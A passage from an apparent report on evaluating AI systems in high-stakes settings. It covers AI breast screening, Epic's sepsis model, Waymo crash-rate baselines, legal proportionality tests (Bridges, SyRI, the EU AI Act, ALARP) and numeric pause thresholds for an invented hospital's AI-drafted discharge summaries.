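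The higher sensitivity doesn't settle this, because it is calculated from the same two counts: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5%. Sensitivity would have risen to 78% even if the rate between screenings had stayed at 1.76. More reassuringly, Gommers and colleagues found the improvement in invasive cancers but not in cancers that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. The trial did not test whether fewer women died.

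*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no sign that AI had reduced detection. The hospital group could plan a similar check partway through a pilot.

Detection rates were also higher with AI in routine screening. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark's national programme, it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain. Still, these studies make it less likely that the Swedish result depended on trial conditions.

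### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

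In a 2021 test on 38,455 patients at the University of Michigan, the sepsis model scored 0.63. At the alert level used in the test, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and pools three outside studies of the model, for a combined score of 0.65.

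One possible reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on the order can be accurate and still come too late to help. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that an overall accuracy score does not show how many cases or false alarms staff would see at the alert threshold they use.

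Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it performed better than the first version at every site. Hospitals still had reason to check Epic's claim because of the 2021 result.

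The alerts still take a lot of staff time. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases there.

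Running both versions silently, with their alerts hidden from staff, would have given a cleaner test. The hospitals were already acting on the second version's alerts, and an alert might have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The alert could then have been counted as correct partly because the doctor had responded to it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred a silent test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that wants a silent test therefore needs to run it before staff rely on the system.

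By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new model reduces deaths.

### Driverless cars and the choice of baseline

The driverless-taxi company Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Its figures for crashes that injured anyone cover the period up to June 2026.

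| City | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |

Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet their apparent benefit was larger in San Francisco because the human crash rate there was more than three times as high. Across all its cities, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

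Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. They read reports of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The San Francisco figure covers earlier years, includes crashes without injuries, and uses a human baseline from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's baseline gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

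A national average would be a poor baseline for comparing Waymo with human drivers, because human crash rates vary by place and hour. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average, and the share of driving done overnight is four times as large for Waymo as for people.

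Comparing crash rates that use different units can be misleading. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

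About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used reports from several companies and found that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people at risk may benefit the public, unless empty cars add to traffic, but this benefit does not show that the software drives better.

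Averages for human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people drive on average and how well a person could drive, and regard both as legitimate comparisons. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs to know which trips they would replace, because a passenger at 2 a.m. might otherwise have driven home drunk or taken a taxi with a sober driver. Waymo notes that no public data allow a full comparison with taxis.

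A more demanding baseline does not always change the measured benefit much. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Di Lillo and colleagues studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the average human driver, but how many fewer depends on the comparison.

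### The cost of delay

If a system is already safer than people, every month of further testing leaves people exposed to a danger the system could have reduced. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* applies this reasoning to driverless cars and calculates that an 80% cut in American road deaths would save more than 31,000 lives a year. De Rugy (2026) also argues in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?* that delay allows avoidable deaths to continue. The argument is serious because people rarely blame a regulator for crashes that a delayed technology would have prevented.

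The cost of a delay depends on how much driving it affects:

lives lost = driverless miles forgone × (human death rate − driverless death rate)

Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites official figures of 39,254 American road deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would have died if humans had driven the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026. An 80% reduction would have saved two or three lives. The same reduction would save about 31,000 lives a year only once driverless cars, or something equally safe, had replaced nearly all human driving. A year's delay now could still lead to that many more deaths if it pushed back the whole transition by a year, but not if companies later caught up.

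The driverless death rate is also unknown. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance. With so few crashes, the true rate could be from about a sixth of the human average to nearly five times that average. The engineer Phil Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around two billion miles. Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Its large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the 80% figure is an extrapolation.

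Zipper raises two further problems. Companies keep updating their software, so miles driven by an old version may not describe the new one. Cheap and pleasant robotaxis could also lead people to travel more by car. If driverless cars cut deaths per mile by 80%, driving would have to grow to five times its current level to cancel the gain, but if they cut them by only 20%, a 25% increase would be enough.

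A hasty launch can itself cause delay. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, one involving Uber and one Cruise, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down those companies' programmes.

Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* makes a more careful version of the argument. It calls for rapid expansion once a manufacturer has demonstrated a safety record like Waymo's. This avoids crediting one company with another's results and allows testing first.

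If the hospital group's estimates are right, waiting a year would mean one more serious injury, so waiting a month to test clinicians on planted omissions would mean about a twelfth of an injury on average. If the test showed that clinicians miss 70% of omissions, the group could expect the system to cause seven injuries a year, four more than the summaries it replaces.

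## Weighing harm against benefit

On average, the invented hospital group's AI system would prevent one serious injury a year and save 16,700 hours of writing. The board's decision is hard because those figures are uncertain. An ordinary year could bring seven injuries instead of two, and one bad update could cause about 12. To weigh harm against benefit, the board must decide how to treat harm that is possible but unproven, and whether saved hours can make up for injured patients. Judges, safety engineers and medical-device regulators all have rules for such comparisons, but they disagree about what may count, especially whether money may.

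### The four-stage test

British judges use four questions to test proportionality. The questions come from a sanctions case about an Iranian bank and appear in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Chung and Crafer turn a similar German sequence into a procedure for organisations that want to use AI. In their example, a city plans to put facial-recognition cameras in 15 busy parks for two years.

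| Question | Cameras in parks | AI-drafted discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aim important enough? | Less violent crime | More clinical time and fewer omitted dose changes |
| Does the measure help to achieve it? | Only if the cameras work in crowds and poor light, and crime doesn't simply move elsewhere | Only if drafts save time after clinicians have checked them properly |
| Would something less harmful do? | Better lighting, more patrols, or ordinary cameras with a person watching | Ordinary software that copies dose changes from the prescribing record |
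| Is the remaining harm justified? | Lost privacy and false matches, against crimes prevented | New errors, against errors prevented and hours saved |

Many proposals should fail at the third question, usually called necessity, before anyone weighs harm against benefit. If better lighting reduced violence as much as the cameras would, the city would have no reason to scan visitors' faces. It also wouldn't need to decide how much privacy a prevented assault is worth, because lighting would be better for privacy and no worse for safety.

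The city can avoid this result by describing its aim narrowly. Chung and Crafer imagine it arguing that ordinary cameras cannot identify people in real time. Lighting and patrols are serious alternatives if the aim is to reduce violence, but not if the aim is to recognise wanted people as they walk past. Only facial recognition can do that, so defining the aim this way decides the third question in advance. An organisation should therefore write down its aim before it looks at products.

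The outcome also depends on how the question is worded. Chung and Crafer reject a measure if a less restrictive one is equally effective. The British judges ask whether a less intrusive measure could be used without "unacceptably compromising the objective", so a slightly less effective alternative can still rule out the proposal.

For the hospital group, the answer to the third question might be to change the system without stopping it. If the prescribing record already holds the new dose, ordinary software could copy it into the summary and the AI system could draft the rest. Clinicians would save nearly as much time, and the omission that causes the injuries would be much rarer. Changes that a specialist makes by telephone would still be missing until somebody entered them.

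In ForHumanity's pre-launch procedure, a risk committee first examines whether AI is the only or best solution. An ethics committee then assesses the effects on fundamental rights and carries out the proportionality study, and a data-protection assessment follows. The written study must list the alternatives and explain why the organisation rejected them, state the residual risk, and show how the organisation responded to the people affected. Independent auditors must be able to check the study.

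It is sensible to have a separate committee assess necessity, because people who have spent months designing safeguards for a system may find it hard to conclude that nobody needs the system. The procedure helps less with the last question, because Chung and Crafer's draft lists what to consider but gives no scale for deciding when the remaining burden is too great.

### Facial recognition in court

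South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between 2017 and 2019. Its cameras compared passers-by with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and the software deleted the image of anyone it did not match. The court's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), estimates that the cameras scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, in a Cardiff street and at a defence exhibition. He argued that the police had violated his right to a private life.

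Neither side disputed the aim or the usefulness of the cameras, and Bridges's lawyers did not argue on appeal about less intrusive measures, so the only remaining question was whether the benefit outweighed the harm. The first deployment had led to two arrests. The second had identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The harm to Bridges was very small, because the software processed his face almost instantly and no officer saw any information about him. The Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that the use was proportionate.

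His lawyers argued that the lower court should have counted everyone who walked past the cameras. The judges replied that a negligible impact does not become weightier because other people share it, and that balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication". That seems to contradict how analysts calculate expected harm, which is to multiply by exposure.

The two can be reconciled because the harms differ in kind. Two injuries in 100,000 summaries is a risk of 1 in 50,000 per summary. That is a small risk for any one patient, but two people are still badly hurt. When a camera scans 10,000 faces and deletes the scans, each person suffers only a slight intrusion.

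Facial recognition can also do rarer and more serious harm by matching the wrong person. The force's procedure set a maximum false-alert rate of 1 in 1,000. If that meant one per 1,000 faces scanned, 500,000 scans could have produced 500 false alerts without breaking the limit. The judges did not have to count these people, because Bridges had challenged two particular deployments at which the police had wrongly arrested nobody. They accepted that a court reviewing a general policy might need to consider everyone it affects. A hospital board approving a system for 100,000 summaries is deciding on a general policy, so it has to multiply the risk per summary by 100,000.

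Bridges won his case anyway, on three other grounds. The force's documents left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. Its data-protection assessment wrongly assumed that using the cameras did not infringe privacy rights. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. There was no clear evidence of bias, but the judges held that the police had a duty to investigate. Having an officer check every match did not satisfy that duty, since people also misidentify faces. Likewise, clinicians' signatures don't excuse the hospital group from testing whether its system omits more for some patients than for others.

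A later challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy in London failed in April 2026. The policy allows the force to use the technology only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thompson, a volunteer community worker, had suffered the kind of harm that was missing from Bridges's case. The software wrongly matched him with his brother, and police stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

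The claimants had not challenged the policy's proportionality, so the court did not weigh Thompson's experience against the policy's benefits. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the court did not consider whether the police needed the technology or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that Carlo directs, reports in *Facial recognition fight* that Thompson has said he intends to appeal and that it is raising money for the appeal.

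Neither the High Court nor the appeal judges in Bridges's case decided whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. A police force that cites these rulings has good authority on clear rules and some on balance, but very little on necessity.

### A secret fraud model

The Hague District Court (2020) considered alternatives in a case about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. SyRI combined up to 17 categories of data from public bodies and flagged people whose records suggested fraud. A flag could stay on a register for two years, and the authorities did not have to tell the person flagged.

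The judges accepted the aim of combating fraud. The government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody contested the figures. The claimants, who included civil society groups, argued that stricter checks on applications would solve the problem. The judges found too little evidence that such checks would cover what SyRI was meant to do. The claimants also said that SyRI had achieved nothing so far, but the judges did not require the state to prove in advance that it worked.

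On both points, the challengers had to supply evidence that the government was better placed to collect. Courts have reasons to defer to a legislature, but a hospital board has no such reason to defer to its supplier or project team. The board should expect them to show that the system works and that simpler options do not.

SyRI failed at the last stage. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret because people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the judges could not check how the model worked or whether anyone had properly validated it. The people it flagged could hardly defend themselves. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and outsiders could not tell whether it singled out people because they were poor or had an immigrant background. The court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human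 Rights*, describes the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

They found that the law's safeguards were too weak to justify the intrusion on privacy, largely because nobody could verify them. They did not calculate that the loss of privacy was worth more than the money lost to fraud. The government was reasonably worried about fraudsters, but it could have met part of the objection by letting an independent auditor examine the model in confidence. A hospital board faces a similar problem if a supplier says its system is well tested but won't show the tests, and it should then give the supplier's safeguards no credit.

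### Putting numbers on the balance

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed a formula for the last stage of the test:

weight = (interference × importance of the right × reliability) ÷ (benefit × importance of the aim × reliability)

Interference and benefit each score 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (severe interference or great benefit). The importance of the right and of the aim means their importance in general, apart from the case at hand. Reliability is 1 if the evidence is certain and lower if it is not. A result above 1 means the interference outweighs the benefit.

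Suppose a city's cameras would interfere severely and certainly with privacy, for a moderate and less certain reduction in crime, and that privacy and safety are equally important in general:

(4 × 1 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1 × 0.5) = 4

The interference outweighs the benefit. Even if a good trial removed all doubt about the benefit, the result would fall only to 2, and the cameras would still fail the proportionality test. The benefit would have to be both great and certain to produce a tie.

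The formula discounts both benefits and harms when the evidence for them is weak. Discounting benefits makes sense because suppliers often promise more than they deliver, but discounting harms would give a better result to an organisation that tested its system poorly. If the evidence for a severe interference scored 0.5, the interference would count for 2 instead of 4. A board can avoid rewarding poor testing by using the upper end of the plausible range for harm.

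The result also depends on the chosen spacing of the scores, for example when weighing a severe harm with a reliability of 0.5 against a moderate benefit that is certain.

| Scores for light, moderate and severe | Harm | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75, so the benefit wins |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 1, a tie |
| 1, 4, 16 | 8 | 4 | 2, so the harm wins |

All three scales rank the grades in the same order but lead to different verdicts. Multiplying FMEA scores has the same problem. The formula can't settle a close case, but it is useful for showing where two people disagree, for example about the severity of the interference or the quality of the evidence.

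### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers usually start with an activity that people want to continue and ask whether to add another precaution. Under the *Edwards* rule, known as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), they stop only when the cost of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under ordinary cost–benefit analysis, they would stop earlier, as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit.

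The difference can determine whether the hospital group pays for a safeguard. Suppose a weekly audit would catch the bad update after two weeks instead of eight, preventing about nine of the 12 serious injuries. If such an update happens once in 20 years, the audit prevents an average of 0.45 injuries a year. If the group values preventing a serious injury at £200,000, the audit is worth £90,000 a year.

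If the audit costs £150,000 a year, it fails a cost–benefit test. Under ALARP, the group has to pay for it unless £150,000 is grossly disproportionate to £90,000. There is no fixed ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, but 1.7 to 1 would be hard to describe that way. (These prices are as invented as the injuries.)

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues combine this rule with Alexy's formula and apply both to drafts of the EU's AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans unacceptable-risk systems, places extensive duties on high-risk ones, requires some transparency about limited-risk ones, and leaves minimal-risk ones largely unregulated. Novelli and colleagues match the banned systems to the engineers' intolerable risks, the high and limited levels to tolerable risks, and the minimal level to broadly acceptable ones.

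They object that the Act assigns most systems to a level by area of use, such as policing or education, when the actual danger depends on the setting. They would test the choice of level itself:

result = burden of the level's rules on the system's purpose ÷ importance of protecting the threatened right

This version assumes that the purpose and the right have equal general importance, and it leaves out reliability. The burden scores 16 for a ban, 4 for the high-risk rules, 2 for the limited-risk rules and 1 for the minimal level. The importance of protecting the right scores 16 (major), 4 (severe), 2 (moderate) or 1 (light). Novelli and colleagues suggest that the burden divided by this importance should fall between 1 and 4, with rules above 4 being grossly disproportionate and rules below 1 too soft. As under ALARP, the burden may exceed the value of the protection, but not grossly.

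If a police system threatens privacy and the need to protect privacy is severe, a ban gives 16 ÷ 4 = 4 and the high-risk rules give 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so both are acceptable. If the need is major, a ban gives 1 and the high-risk rules give 0.25, so only a ban is acceptable. The result therefore depends on whether the threat to privacy is "severe" or "major", which arithmetic cannot determine. The paper's worked figures also use a score of 8, which is not on its scale.

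Novelli and colleagues' proposal to judge systems by where they are used is more convincing than the numbers. The same face-matching software can pose very different risks in a locked laboratory and at a political protest. However, judging by setting is less predictable. They accept that fixed areas of use make approval and monitoring easier, and that their method could complicate the Act's procedures.

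### Medical devices and the cost of precautions

An organisation can satisfy ALARP by taking every reasonable precaution and still run a system that does more harm than good. European medical-device law addresses this by also requiring manufacturers to judge whether the overall balance of benefit and risk is acceptable, after they have reduced risks "as far as possible". The law defines that phrase to mean as far as they can without worsening the balance.

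*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of an electrosurgical device. Reducing its power below the effective level would lower the risk but stop the device from working, so the law does not require that reduction. Similarly, the hospital group could eliminate AI omissions by making clinicians rewrite every summary from scratch, but it would also lose the benefit of the AI drafts. If, after every sensible precaution, AI drafts still injured more patients than handwritten summaries, the system would fail the overall judgment.

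Device law balances medical benefit against medical risk. Whether manufacturers may also consider cost has been disputed for years. In 2010 the European Commission objected to the international risk-management standard for devices because, in the standard, "as far as possible" meant much the same as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A later European version required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". Organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk, and one piece of advice to companies was to put the economic analysis in a separate document.

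The same dispute arose over the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", but omitted the definition that protects benefits in device law. The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible", with the remaining risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported the Parliament. They argue that a developer can always add one more safeguard, that the public pays for expensive ones, and that a ban on considering cost leads companies to conceal their calculations. They would use the factors from negligence law: the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions, and the effect of precautions on the activity's usefulness.

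The objection is that companies would be weighing their own costs against other people's rights, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection and want regulators and affected people to take part in the judgment. But a strict rule may not avoid the problem. In a shorter article on the same research, Fraser (2023) notes that companies can claim to have reduced a risk as far as possible once they meet the "state of the art", which technical standards and the practices of large companies help define. He questions whether standards bodies or technology companies have the expertise or legitimacy to decide which risks to human rights are acceptable.

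The final Act kept "technically feasible" but dropped "reasonably", so it does not settle whether developers may weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads it as allowing developers to stop when a further measure would be grossly disproportionate. The Act's frequent references to "appropriate" measures support this reading. But "technically feasible" describes what engineers can do, whatever the price, and the Commission rejected a similar reading for medical devices. A developer would be unwise to refuse an effective safeguard because of cost alone. It should still record the cost openly, because hidden calculations are the worst outcome under either reading.

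### Rights and money share no scale

Critics of balancing say that nobody can work out how much privacy equals an arrest, or how many saved hours equal a brain bleed. Novelli and colleagues partly agree. They consider cost–benefit analysis too crude for fundamental rights because it reduces everything to one number, usually a market price. But they cite the economist Amartya Sen's argument that people can choose rationally between values that can't be measured on a common scale.

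Weighing harm against benefit often doesn't require a common scale. If one option is less harmful and works just as well, the answer to the necessity question decides the choice. If the harm is slight and the benefit great, as the judges found in Bridges's case, the benefit is clearly larger. The objection matters when both are substantial. At seven injuries a year, the hospital group's system would cause four more than handwritten summaries and save 16,700 hours, or about 4,200 hours for each extra injury. A board can call that unacceptable without assigning a monetary value to the injuries or the hours.

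The hours may still matter for safety, because clinicians who spend them with patients may prevent other injuries. The group should count the prevented injuries if it can measure them. If it can't, it would do better to leave the hours out of the safety comparison and use them to choose between options that are about equally safe.

### Who bears the harm

A total can improve while some people become much worse off. Suppose one of the group's hospitals records most dose changes in ward notes, where the AI system often misses them.

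| Serious injuries a year | Handwritten | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that uses ward notes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All other hospitals | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

The group as a whole has one fewer injury, but patients at one hospital face three times the risk. The usual defence, that refusing the system would leave more patients injured elsewhere, holds only if the group must make the same choice everywhere. If the hospital with the ward notes keeps writing summaries by hand, the total falls to one injury a year, and no hospital is worse off.

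A board could adopt the rule that no identifiable group of patients may be worse off than under the baseline. To apply it, the board would have to compare omissions by hospital and type of patient rather than count injuries, because one hospital's injury count could double by chance. The comparison should also cover race and sex, since the Bridges ruling requires public bodies to make reasonable enquiries about such differences even when nobody has found any.

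### Harms that no benefit can justify

Another objection is that balancing makes every right negotiable if the promised benefit is large enough. The AI Act addresses this by banning some practices, including social scoring and the use of systems that exploit vulnerable people. Teichmann compares these to the engineers' category of intolerable risks, which no reasonable safeguard could make acceptable.

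The EU's AI Act generally bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, but makes exceptions for serious crimes, terrorist threats and missing people. British judges found two uses of similar technology proportionate, but they were considering its effect on one man on two days. The EU's legislators had to consider how police across the EU might use it.

When legislators ban something, they have often already weighed harm against benefit for a whole class of cases. The main advantage of a ban is that people who would profit from an exception can't redo that weighing whenever it suits them. Novelli and colleagues would give up some of this advantage by letting organisations dispute even an "unacceptable" classification. They also make Sunstein's point that a ban creates risks of its own. That is a good reason for legislators to review a ban from time to time, but not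 to let each operator argue for its own exemption.

The hospital group could set an absolute limit of its own, for example that nobody may send a draft that no clinician has read. The rule exists for days when staff are short and a manager could make a persuasive case for sending a few hundred unread drafts.

### The board's decision

The hospital group's figures now give three different answers.

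| Case | Serious injuries with AI drafts | With handwritten summaries over the same period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 2 a year | 3 a year | Favourable |
| Upper bound of the 1,000-summary test | About 7 a year | 3 a year | Unproven |
| Bad update, unnoticed for eight weeks | About 12 | About 0.5 | Unacceptable |

The system is expected to prevent an injury and save time, so it passes the last stage, provided no simpler software would do the same job. Seven injuries are unlikely, but the test can't rule them out.

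The group can reduce this uncertainty with a larger test. If clinicians miss 20% of omissions, the AI system matches the handwritten baseline at an omission rate of 0.3%. To rule out a rate above 0.3% when the true rate is 0.2%, the group would need to check about 12,000 drafts, or roughly six weeks' output. Until then, it could limit the system to a tenth of its summaries, which would cut the upper bound by the same factor, to about 0.7 injuries a year.

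The bad update is harder to judge because, even if one happened every 20 years, injuries would average about 2.6 a year, still below the three a year with handwritten summaries.

The board should refuse anyway, because most of the 12 injuries from a bad update are avoidable. An audit that catches the update after two weeks would preserve the drafts and nearly all the savings, so running the system without one fails on necessity. It also fails under ALARP, since the cost of the audit is not grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. With the audit, the long-run average would be about 2.15 injuries a year. A bad update would still injure about as many patients in two weeks as handwritten summaries do in a year, so the board may want an even faster check. It can approve the system only if something cuts the eight weeks short, and it must decide in advance how many omissions would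 stop the drafts.

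## Setting the thresholds

The board of the invented hospital group will run the AI system only if something stops a bad run of drafts early, so it needs numerical thresholds. A rule such as "stop if quality falls" leaves out how far quality has to fall. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for thresholds that are clear, based on evidence and usable in practice. It also recommends setting a number even when that number is uncertain, so that people can tell when they are getting close to it.

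### What to put a limit on

An organisation can limit the harm done, the estimated risk, what the model is able to do, or how far a safeguard may weaken.

| Limit on | Example | What it catches early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Three serious injuries within eight weeks | Very little, because patients are already hurt | Near misses, and injuries that take months to come to light |
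| Estimated risk | More than three expected injuries a year | Several small changes that add up | Anything the estimate leaves out |
| Model capability | A new version can issue prescriptions as well as draft letters | New dangers, before anyone uses the model | Changes in how people use the same model |
| Failure of a safeguard | Clinicians catch fewer than 70% of planted omissions | Weaker checking while the drafts look normal | A model that gets much worse while clinicians check as well as ever |

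A limit on harm takes effect only after the first patients have been harmed, but it is the only kind of limit that also works for failures nobody thought to list. It is easy to set too tightly. If a sound system causes an average of two independent injuries a year, two injuries will fall within eight weeks of each other by chance in about one year in three. Three within eight weeks should happen in fewer than one year in ten.

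Capability limits matter less to the hospital group than to the companies that build the most advanced models. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks that call for a response, such as a deployment pause, when a model reaches a certain capability. Few of these limits are numerical. Jackson and colleagues quote one exception from the policy of the start-up Magic, which sets a limit at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's costs for certain operations at least tenfold.

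### The break-even point

Handwritten summaries lead to three serious injuries a year in the example. The AI system does equally well when:

100,000 summaries × omission rate × share clinicians miss × 5% = 3

The omission rate times the share of omissions that reviewers miss must therefore stay at or below 0.06%. If reviewers catch 80% of omissions, the break-even omission rate is 0.3%, as used earlier. If the omission rate stays at 0.2%, reviewers must catch at least 70%, so the catch rate needs a threshold as well as the omission rate.

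| Drafts that omit the dose change | Lowest catch rate that still breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.2% | 70% |
| 0.3% | 80% |
| 0.6% | 90% |
| 3% (the bad update) | 98% |

Besides separate limits on the model and the reviewers, the group needs a limit on the share of signed summaries that lack the change, which depends on both. An omission rate of 0.28% and a catch rate of 72% would each pass the separate limits, but the group would expect 3.9 injuries a year. The combined limit is 0.06%, the same as the rate in the old handwritten summaries.

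The 5% chance that a missed omission injures someone was the least certain number in the harm estimate. It cancels out here because it applies to both handwritten and AI-drafted summaries, so the group can compare omissions without knowing how often they cause injuries. This works only if omissions from both sources are equally dangerous. If the AI system tends to drop last-minute changes, and those are the most dangerous omissions, the true break-even rate is lower.

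The break-even rate of 0.06% is the upper limit for the threshold. A system running at exactly that rate prevents no injuries on balance, and it may cause more through failures the group didn't list. The board could reasonably stop the system well below that rate.

### Pausing on a suspicion

Often the group will not know whether the system is faulty. Suppose a sound system yields a benefit B each week, a faulty one does net harm H, and p is the probability of a fault. Another week of running is worth, on average:

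(1 − p) × B − p × H

A pause is worth zero, because the group gives up the benefit and avoids the harm. The group should therefore pause when p exceeds B ÷ (B + H). If H is 19 times B, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

In the example, the AI system would injure about 1.4 more patients a week during the bad update than handwritten summaries do, while a sound system prevents one injury in 52 weeks. Counting only injuries, H is about 72 times B, so the group should pause at a probability of 1.4%. The ratio falls to 19 if the group also counts the hours saved, at about £32 an hour, and keeps the value of a serious injury at £200,000. A board that leaves saved hours out of its safety comparison should use the 1.4% threshold.

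A 5% threshold means accepting false alarms. If the group paused whenever the probability reached exactly 5%, it would find no fault in 19 pauses out of 20. Staff will lose patience with the false alarms unless the board has told them to expect this.

The formula also leaves out any losses from pausing beyond the lost benefit. The group may have to pay for overtime, and clinicians who are out of practice may write worse summaries than they used to. If these losses total C a week, the threshold becomes (B + C) ÷ (B + H). With C at three times B, it rises from 5% to 20%. A good fallback keeps C low, so a group that has one can justify pausing on weaker evidence.

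The formula also simplifies by putting harm and benefit on one scale, treating each week separately, and leaving out what the group might learn during a pause. It assumes a single kind of fault, too. If a mild fault raised the omission rate to 0.4%, the group would expect four injuries a year, one more than with handwritten summaries. On injuries alone, H would then equal B and the threshold would be 50%. So the group should pause for a mild fault when it is more likely than not, and for a severe one when the probability is a few per cent.

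### Limits from dams, nuclear power and aviation

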